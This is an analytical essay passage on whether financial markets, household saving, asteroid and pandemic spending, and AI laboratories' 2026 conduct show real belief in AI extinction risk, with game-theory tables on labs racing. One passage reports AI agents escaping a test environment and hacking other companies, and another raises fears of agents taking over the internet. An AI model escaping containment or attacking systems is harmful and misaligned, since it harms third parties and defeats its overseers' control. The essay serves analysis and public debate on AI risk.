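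Companies' demand for capital has the opposite effect. Halperin points out that technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, with Meta raising about $27 billion in a single bond issue. He thinks this borrowing is probably already raising interest rates. Such a rise would show only that companies expect AI to be profitable, but it could look like evidence that lenders fear extinction.

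Most of these objections concern growth. In the models that Chow and colleagues review, a higher chance of extinction always raises interest rates if nothing else changes, even when AI invents new goods or people compare themselves with their neighbours. But someone who comes to believe that AI could kill everyone is also likely to change her mind about jobs, growth and inequality.

Some people also doubt that a person who expects doom would spend more. Her savings matter only if she survives, so she may plan for that case and ignore the other. The rule already accounts for this, because it reduces the value of savings only by the chance that she won't be there to use them. But she may think money will be especially useful if humanity survives. If she sees a 20% chance of extinction and expects a dollar to be worth 1.5 times as much in the remaining 80% of cases, perhaps because AI has taken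 her job, a saved dollar is worth 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times as much to her as a dollar today. She should therefore save more, even though she takes the danger seriously. She might also save to help prevent the catastrophe, or because she doesn't want to buy more than she already does.

### Separating probability from the value of money

Prices have the same identification problem as an individual's bets. The price of a claim that pays one dollar if an event occurs shows only the product p × m, where p is the probability of the event and m is the value to investors of a dollar if it occurs, relative to a dollar today.

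For example, suppose one-year insurance against a government defaulting on a $100 bond costs 40 cents, and a lender would lose $40 in a default. If money is equally valuable to investors whether or not the government defaults, this price implies a 1% chance of default. But governments often default when people are poor. If a dollar would be worth twice as much to investors after a default, the same price implies a chance of only about 0.5%. Chow and colleagues use a similar calculation to remove the risk of default from their interest rates. That is reasonable because they want to know what lenders charge for the risk, not how likely lenders think default is.

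If the event is extinction, m is zero, as it is for personal bets on the end of the world. The danger can therefore affect prices only by lowering the value of all other claims on the future. If the chance of extinction by 2046 rose from zero to 20%, every asset that pays out only in 2046 would lose a fifth of its value.

Andrews and Farboodi used this to test one explanation for the fall in yields. A change in the chance of extinction should equally affect an ordinary government bond and an inflation-protected one that pay out on the same date, so the ratio of their prices should stay the same. Around the AI releases, the ratio rose for bonds with nine or more years to run. A lower chance of extinction therefore can't fully explain the fall in yields, although it could explain part of it. Investors may also have expected lower inflation in the long run. The test can't distinguish extinction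 from extreme abundance, which would also make money worthless to investors.

To get a number for investors' beliefs, a researcher has to fill in the value of money by assumption. Andrews and Farboodi's calculation assumes that:

- one typical investor can represent the whole market;
- AI's effect on growth begins after about ten years;
- the date of an extreme outcome has nothing to do with how fast AI makes the economy grow;
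- γ is 2.

They call some of these assumptions implausible. The estimate depends heavily on γ, which measures how much investors dislike uneven consumption. If γ were 1, the same fall in yields would imply that each release lowered expected growth by about 0.1 points instead of 0.05. Misjudging γ by a factor of two would therefore mean misjudging the change in investors' beliefs by the same factor.

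Market prices also give more weight to the views of investors with more money. A pension fund that ignores AI may affect bond prices far more than a thousand households that worry about it. Even a perfect method for inferring beliefs from prices would therefore show what investors think, weighted by their wealth and willingness to trade. It could miss the views of voters who own no bonds, and legislatures answer to those voters too.

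### Saving under the fear of death

Household studies can measure people's beliefs and savings separately, which avoids some of these problems. Chow and colleagues review several studies of people who learned that they would live longer or shorter than they had thought.

A new treatment for AIDS greatly increased life expectancy in Malawi. By comparing places that received it at different times, researchers found that people saved more and spent more on education once it was available. In another study in Malawi, where many people were too pessimistic about survival, researchers gave people accurate information, and they went on to invest more in farming and livestock. In a study of Huntington's disease, which typically shortens life to about 60 years, people who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

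These are good reasons to think that people who expect to die sooner save less. But a villager has seen neighbours die of AIDS, and a carrier of the Huntington's gene has a test result and often a sick parent, while someone who has read an article about AGI has nothing comparable. The carrier can also leave money to relatives who will outlive her, but extinction would leave no one to inherit. The effect on saving should therefore be stronger for someone who accepts that extinction is likely.

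The closest historical parallel is the fear of nuclear war, and the economist Joel Slemrod studied how it related to saving. He compared 19 developed countries in the 1980s and found signs that people saved less where more of them thought nuclear war likely. He and others also compared American saving over the Cold War with opinion polls and the Doomsday Clock, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' rating of how close the world is to disaster. With the political scientist Bruce Russett, he used a 1990 survey of 431 Americans to compare people's fear of war with their own saving.

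Chow and colleagues write that in the American studies greater fear went with higher saving, which would contradict both the theory and the comparison between countries. This is probably a mistake, because they present the studies as support for their argument, and the title of Russett and Slemrod's paper, *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, describes the opposite relationship.

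These results have the expected sign, but they are only correlations. Countries where people feared war may have had more generous pensions or younger populations, and anxious people may save less for reasons unrelated to nuclear war. Many people would also survive a nuclear war, and they might badly need their savings or find their savings destroyed. The studies suggest that fear of catastrophe can affect how people handle their money, but they don't show how large the effect would be for extinction.

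Nobody seems to have published a similar study of whether people who worry about AI save less. Such a study would need to be large, because a moderate risk has a small effect on saving. Suppose a worker has $100,000 to divide between the present and her retirement in twenty years, with no interest, no impatience and γ at 1. She would save half if she were sure to reach retirement.

| Her chance of extinction before retirement | Amount she saves |
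|---|---|
| 0% | $50,000 |
| 5% | $48,700 |
| 20% | $44,400 |
| 90% | $9,100 |

A worker who accepts the AI researchers' median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction would save more than 97% as much as one who thinks extinction impossible. Her income, age and number of children would each affect her saving more, so if she saved like everyone else, a researcher could not conclude that she didn't believe the estimate.

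A study would also have to ask people what they fear. More than half of the respondents in the five-country survey of 2025 worried about AI's effect on jobs, which is a reason to save more. If they also feared extinction, which is a reason to save less, the two effects could cancel out, and they would save as much as people who had never thought about AI.

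## How societies treat other catastrophes, and how believers in AI risk act

Almost nobody doubts that there will be another pandemic. If governments underfund protection against pandemics too, disbelief can't be the main reason, and the real reason may also affect how they treat AGI. A second comparison is with people who say that AI has a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe. If they keep building it, believing in the danger isn't enough to make people stop, and their conduct may show what else is needed.

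### Asteroids

Astronomers estimate the danger from asteroids by counting craters and the asteroids themselves. An asteroid at least a kilometre wide, large enough to cause a global disaster, hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years. Searches have found more than 95% of the asteroids this large, and none of those is on course to hit us in the next century. If the undiscovered 5% are as likely to hit us as the average asteroid of this size, the remaining chance of an impact is about 1 in 10 million a year.

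NASA spent about $4 million finding near-Earth asteroids in 2009, $40 million in 2014 and $150 million on planetary defence in 2019. In 2022 its DART spacecraft, which cost about $325 million, hit a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. NASA is also building a $1.2 billion space telescope to look for asteroids that earlier searches missed. It has been slower to find smaller asteroids. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but by 2025 it had found fewer than half.

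It isn't clear that this is neglect. Suppose a kilometre-wide asteroid would kill a tenth of humanity. The remaining danger would then kill 80 people a year on average, about three of them American. At $10 million per life, removing all of it would be worth about $32 million a year to the United States, which is less than NASA spends on asteroids. Chevalier's calculation, that asteroid spending implies a value of only $750,000 per life, suggests instead that spending is too low. Both calculations could describe the same budget, because the implied value depends on how many lives the spending saves. Spending $150 million a year works out at $750,000 per life if it saves 200 lives, but $50 million if it saves three.

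The median sceptic in the 2023 debate study put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, or about 1 in 65,000 a year. That is roughly 150 times the remaining chance of a large asteroid impact. If a country accepted this estimate and spent as much per unit of probability on AI risk as on asteroid defence, it would spend over $20 billion a year. But asteroid defence is an unusually easy case, because people know what telescopes will find, nobody profits from impacts, and NASA can act without asking China to do the same.

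### Pandemics since Covid

The British government's National Risk Register gives a pandemic a 5% to 25% chance within five years, or about 1% to 6% a year, and rates its likely impact as catastrophic. Governments have just been through a pandemic, yet they have spent much less on preventing the next one than their own advisers recommended.

In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years on vaccines, tests and early warning. Congress never provided most of the money. If a pandemic as bad as Covid has a 2% chance of starting each year and would kill 1.1 million Americans, the expected toll is 22,000 deaths a year, worth $220 billion at $10 million per life. The plan would have cost at most about $9 billion a year, so it would have been worthwhile if it cut expected deaths by about 4%. Many of Covid's victims were old, and if the value per life is halved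 for that reason, the required cut rises to about 8%.

The international record is similar. In 2021 a panel advising the G20 asked for an extra $15 billion a year, but the Pandemic Fund that governments set up the next year raised only about $2 billion in its first two years. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but the United States had already announced that it would leave the organisation, and did so in January 2026. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled nearly $500 million of projects on mRNA vaccines, the type American companies had developed against Covid in under a year.

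Some of this reflects disagreement about facts. The health department said that mRNA vaccines protected poorly against respiratory infections, which is a doubt about tractability. Some voters also came to think that officials had exaggerated the danger of Covid. But Congress declined to fund the 2021 plan while Americans were still dying of the disease, so its members can hardly have thought pandemics unlikely. Jones estimates that the country gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the pandemic, while the plan would have cost about 0.04% of GDP a year.

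The political scientist Daniel Drezner, who teaches a course on the end of the world, suggests why societies might neglect a catastrophe even if people believe in the risk and care about it. Voters reward politicians who respond well to a crisis, but they rarely ask what would have happened without a precaution, so politicians get almost no credit for preventing a disaster. Few organisations exist mainly to prevent disasters. NASA's office for asteroids is an exception, and it may be one reason why societies have handled the risk from asteroids better than the risk from pandemics.

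Pandemics show that a society can neglect a danger it believes in. But that isn't evidence that society believes in the danger from AGI, which has no past cases from which to estimate a frequency. Precautions against AI can also mean giving up large profits that companies expect from developing AGI sooner, whereas no company expects to profit from hastening the next pandemic.

### Muehlhauser's question

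In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked whether the world's elites would handle the creation of human-level AI well without special efforts by people worried about it. He set out a hopeful argument that he didn't endorse. The argument was that leaders had taken effective measures against asteroids and spent heavily on climate change once they could see the problem. AI would probably give visible signs of its approach too, so they would probably act in time.

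Muehlhauser wasn't comforted, because he thought that elites often failed despite plenty of warning, that AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving without visible signs, and that any safety measures would probably fall short. In *Elites and AI*, a follow-up that collected other people's opinions, he answered his own question with "probably not".

The optimists he quoted expected people who believed in the risk to act on it. Jonah Sinick thought that even people who don't care about the far future would want to prevent a catastrophe. Paul Christiano expected governments and researchers to grow more concerned as AGI came closer, and thought companies would have strong commercial reasons to solve control problems, because a system nobody can control is not much use. The economist James Miller disagreed. He thought rival countries might understand the danger, badly want an agreement, and still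 race, because each would fear the other would go faster.

### Coordination failure between countries

Miller's worry is a case of coordination failure, and the simplest version of it doesn't even need a race. Suppose a safety programme costs C and brings the world a benefit B, spread evenly over everyone alive. A country with 4% of the world's people receives 0.04 × B. If it counts only its own benefit, it will pay for the programme alone only when

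0.04 × B > C, or B > 25 × C.

If a country with 4% of the world's people counts only its own share of the benefits, it would decline to fund a $10 billion programme worth $200 billion to the world, because its share is only $8 billion. A country with 0.1% of the world's people would want total benefits of 1,000 times the cost.

This also affects the size of budgets. Suppose there are 25 equal countries and each doubling of safety spending adds the same benefit, so the value of one more dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent. If the best total for the world is $100 billion, each country, considering only its own citizens, wants a total of only $4 billion. Once that much has been spent, no country wants to add more. The world spends a twenty-fifth of the right amount even though every government estimates the danger correctly and cares about its own citizens as much as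 it should.

A country that cared about foreigners as much as its own people would pay whenever B was greater than C, so one could call this a difference in values. But an enforceable treaty in which everyone paid a share would produce the same spending without changing what anyone cares about, and no treaty could do this for a society that didn't mind the catastrophe.

Coordination failure also explains less than people sometimes claim. The programme in the earlier calculation costs $10 per American and halves the risk of extinction. If the risk is 5%, the programme is worth $250,000 to each American, even ignoring the benefit to other countries. That is 25,000 times the cost, so a selfish United States should fund it even if no other country contributes. If it doesn't, it must doubt the risk or the programme, or its politics must be failing in some way, such as the one Drezner describes.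 Coordination failure better explains why a country won't slow down its own AI companies, since the cost may be enormous and a rival could use the time to overtake it.

### What AI companies did in 2026

Several people who run or work at AI companies have said the danger is large while still helping to build AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and that Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, spoke in 2025 of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Evan Hubinger, who leads an AI safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. These figures describe different outcomes, and Amodei's may include many in which most people survive.

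Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this pledge, and that under its new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced it to pause training. Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories said no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". They asked the American government to support an international effort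 to develop the means of slowing down, as the blogger thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He proposed that companies first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic countries and their companies then agree on standards and limits, and that they finally seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

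Altman agreed and made the same commitment. Musk also endorsed the essay. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought companies could hold back what they developed, but that research itself was unlikely to slow. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* reports that none of the companies had named a model it would delay.

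That changed later in September, when OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In November Anthropic announced that it had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that this is a long time when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

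Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) calls the promise hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate us from dangerous abilities. The waits would then total 84 days, or 12 to 18 months at the length Amodei recommends.

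### How a laboratory can fear the risk and still race

Suppose two laboratories can each race or slow down. The chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing is 5% if both slow down, 15% if only one does, and 20% if both race. Each laboratory values survival at 100, plus a bonus if it leads. Its chance of leading is 50% if both make the same choice, 90% if only it races, and 10% if only its rival races. If the bonus is 50 and both slow down, for example, the outcome is worth 0.95 × (100 + 0.5 × 50), or about 118.8, to each.

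| Bonus for leading | Both slow down | Only this laboratory races | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.8 | 92.7 | 85.9 | 84.0 |
| 20 | 104.5 | 100.3 | 86.7 | 88.0 |
| 50 | 118.8 | 123.3 | 89.3 | 100.0 |

With a bonus of 10, the laboratory slows down whatever its rival does, but with a bonus of 50, each laboratory races whatever the other does. Both then get 100 when they could have had 118.8. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves both worse off. Both laboratories know the risk exactly, and each would prefer that somebody force them both to slow down.

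The middle row is less often discussed and may be closer to the truth. With a bonus of 20, a laboratory wants to slow down if its rival does and to race if its rival races. Each laboratory can then slow down without any threat of punishment, as long as it has good evidence that the other has done so, which outside evaluators might provide. OpenAI complained in November that it was making large safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards, which fits this row well. In the bottom row evaluators wouldn't be enough, because a laboratory that was sure of its rival's restraint would gain 4.5 by cheating, and only a bigger penalty would stop it.

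The bonus could be something other than money. A laboratory might think the world would be better off if it led, because its rival is careless or answers to a dictatorship. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) between the ability to judge how dangerous AI is and the ability to hold back its development when safety requires it. The laboratories in the table can judge the danger but can't hold development back.

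### Whether they mean what they say

A laboratory that didn't believe its own warnings would also keep building. Amodei's September essay came shortly before Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Talk of dangerous power can make a product sound impressive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. Rules that a large company can afford might also ruin a small one. Vice President JD Vance called the companies' requests for regulation "a bit of a Trojan horse".

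The best evidence of sincerity comes from people who gave something up to act on their beliefs. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Kim notes in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that he left before his stock options vested. His resignation is much weaker evidence that the executives who stayed are sincere. But Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, well before he had a company to promote, and in 2026 he asked for a government agency with the power to block dangerous models, including his own.

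Anthropic also gave something up by delaying. It has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to security and safety, and is moving over 100 more employees. But the company also benefited from the delay, so even an insincere company might have accepted it. Anthropic used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems, which protects its models from thieves, and it continued smaller-scale research that will make up part of the lost time.

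### Whether private gains outweigh the danger

A founder may believe in the risk and still think it worth taking, because he will be very rich or powerful if things go well. Amodei himself called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap" in a January 2026 essay reported by Quartz.

Miller gave a reason why investors might ignore the danger. He imagined a bet at poor odds on a racehorse, where the world will end if the horse loses. Suppose the bet costs $100 and pays $150 if the horse wins, and the horse has a 60% chance of winning. This would ordinarily be a bad bet, since it returns $90 on average. But if the horse loses, the gambler's $100 will be worthless whether or not she bet. She need only consider the case where it wins, which leaves her with $150 if she bet and $100 if she didn't, so she bets. The argument works for a small investor whose money doesn't affect whether the race takes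 place, but not for a large laboratory, which makes the catastrophe more likely by taking part. The economist Robin Hanson replied that Miller's assumptions were extreme and unlikely, but he gave no reasons.

Ambition doesn't rule out coordination failure. In the bottom row of the table, the large bonus for leading makes the laboratories race, yet both would still prefer a joint slowdown. Ambition is a separate explanation only for someone who would reject a joint slowdown even if it were certain to hold. An executive might do so if he wanted AI's benefits soon enough. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. These reasons for haste aren't selfish and don't depend on competition.

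### Faith in one's own safety

A laboratory may also race because it thinks the danger comes mostly from others. Suppose it believes the chance of catastrophe is 10% if it leads and 30% if its rival leads. If it slows down alone, it has a 10% chance of leading, so the overall risk is 28%. If it keeps racing, it has an even chance of leading, so the risk is 20%. Even if haste adds five percentage points, racing still seems safer than slowing down. The rival may reason the same way about itself. They can't both be right, and if the true risk is 20% whoever leads, their race simply raises it to 25%.

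This probability gap is unusual because the laboratory agrees that AI is dangerous in general but makes an exception for itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, comes close to this position. He rejects the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with fixed odds, and says that with the right choices developers can make the risks "very small". His 25% may therefore be an average over futures in which developers are careful and futures in which they are careless, with Anthropic's plans among the careful ones.

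In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build it first (coordination), that its benefits are great (values), and that he believes it can be built safely (probability). Any one of these might be enough to keep him building. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that safe AI was impossible. The critic thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build it safely, or why it would notice if it couldn't. thezvi would also like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined, which would show whether coordination is all that holds him back.

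Tractability also affects Amodei's view of pausing. He thinks pausing made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Now he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

### What an offer to slow down is worth

When laboratories offer to slow down if others do, that is some evidence that they believe in the danger, care about it, and can't act alone. Someone who thought the danger negligible, or the rewards worth any risk, would have little reason to want a joint slowdown.

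The evidence is only partial because a company that makes such an offer gives up nothing if the others refuse. By mid-September the American and Chinese governments had both rejected Amodei's proposal. Companies that are borrowing heavily to keep up with one another might also welcome a joint slowdown for commercial reasons, whatever they think about the risk of extinction. Financial Express' *AI's safety reckoning* (2026) reports that the five largest cloud-computing companies issued about $35 billion of debt a year between 2020 and 2024, and about $170 billion in 2026 by September.

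A company caught in a prisoner's dilemma should want an enforcer, and Anthropic's proposal fits that explanation better than OpenAI's does. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants laws that would let public agencies or licensed outsiders block a model's training or release. OpenAI's November statement proposes shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes its argument that common standards would keep cautious companies from losing out. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI doesn't say in the statement who would check that laboratories complied, or what would happen to one that didn't. OpenAI's proposal would make sense if the company thought that laboratories only needed to trust one another.

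### How governments have responded

President Trump refused to slow AI down. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes him saying "whoever wins AI wins" and reports that China dismissed Amodei's plan as a "Cold War playbook". According to *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026), the White House science adviser told laboratories they were free to stop if they thought their products were dangerous. That advice is useless in a prisoner's dilemma, because a laboratory that stops while the others continue does worst.

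Trump's stated reason is the race with China, which sounds like a coordination failure between countries, but a president who thought the danger remote would give the same reason. One way to tell would be to offer him a deal that China had accepted and inspectors could verify, and nobody has. Amodei's plan was unlikely to lead to such a deal quickly, because he also wants to keep advanced chips out of China, which gave Beijing a reason to refuse even if it shared his fears.

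The American government has taken some action, however. In July Fortune (2026) reported that export controls had led to the suspension of two Anthropic models for several weeks, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its own. Since then the White House has backed a voluntary accord that recommends outside evaluators, and has agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Some states have gone further and passed laws on frontier AI. The chief sponsors of three of these laws called the summer's incidents "a warning shot to us all" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

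Muehlhauser's hopeful argument has therefore held up better than he expected in one respect, since people in power saw signs of danger and acted on them. People still dispute whether they have done enough and why they haven't done more. Christiano, who in 2013 expected the control problem to get easier with practice and commercial pressure, joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. He wrote when he joined that if people build superintelligence without more robust ways of aligning it with human aims, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. Wei Dai, another of the people Muehlhauser quoted, had predicted that elites might try to slow AI down at the last minute, and that it would probably be too late to make a difference.
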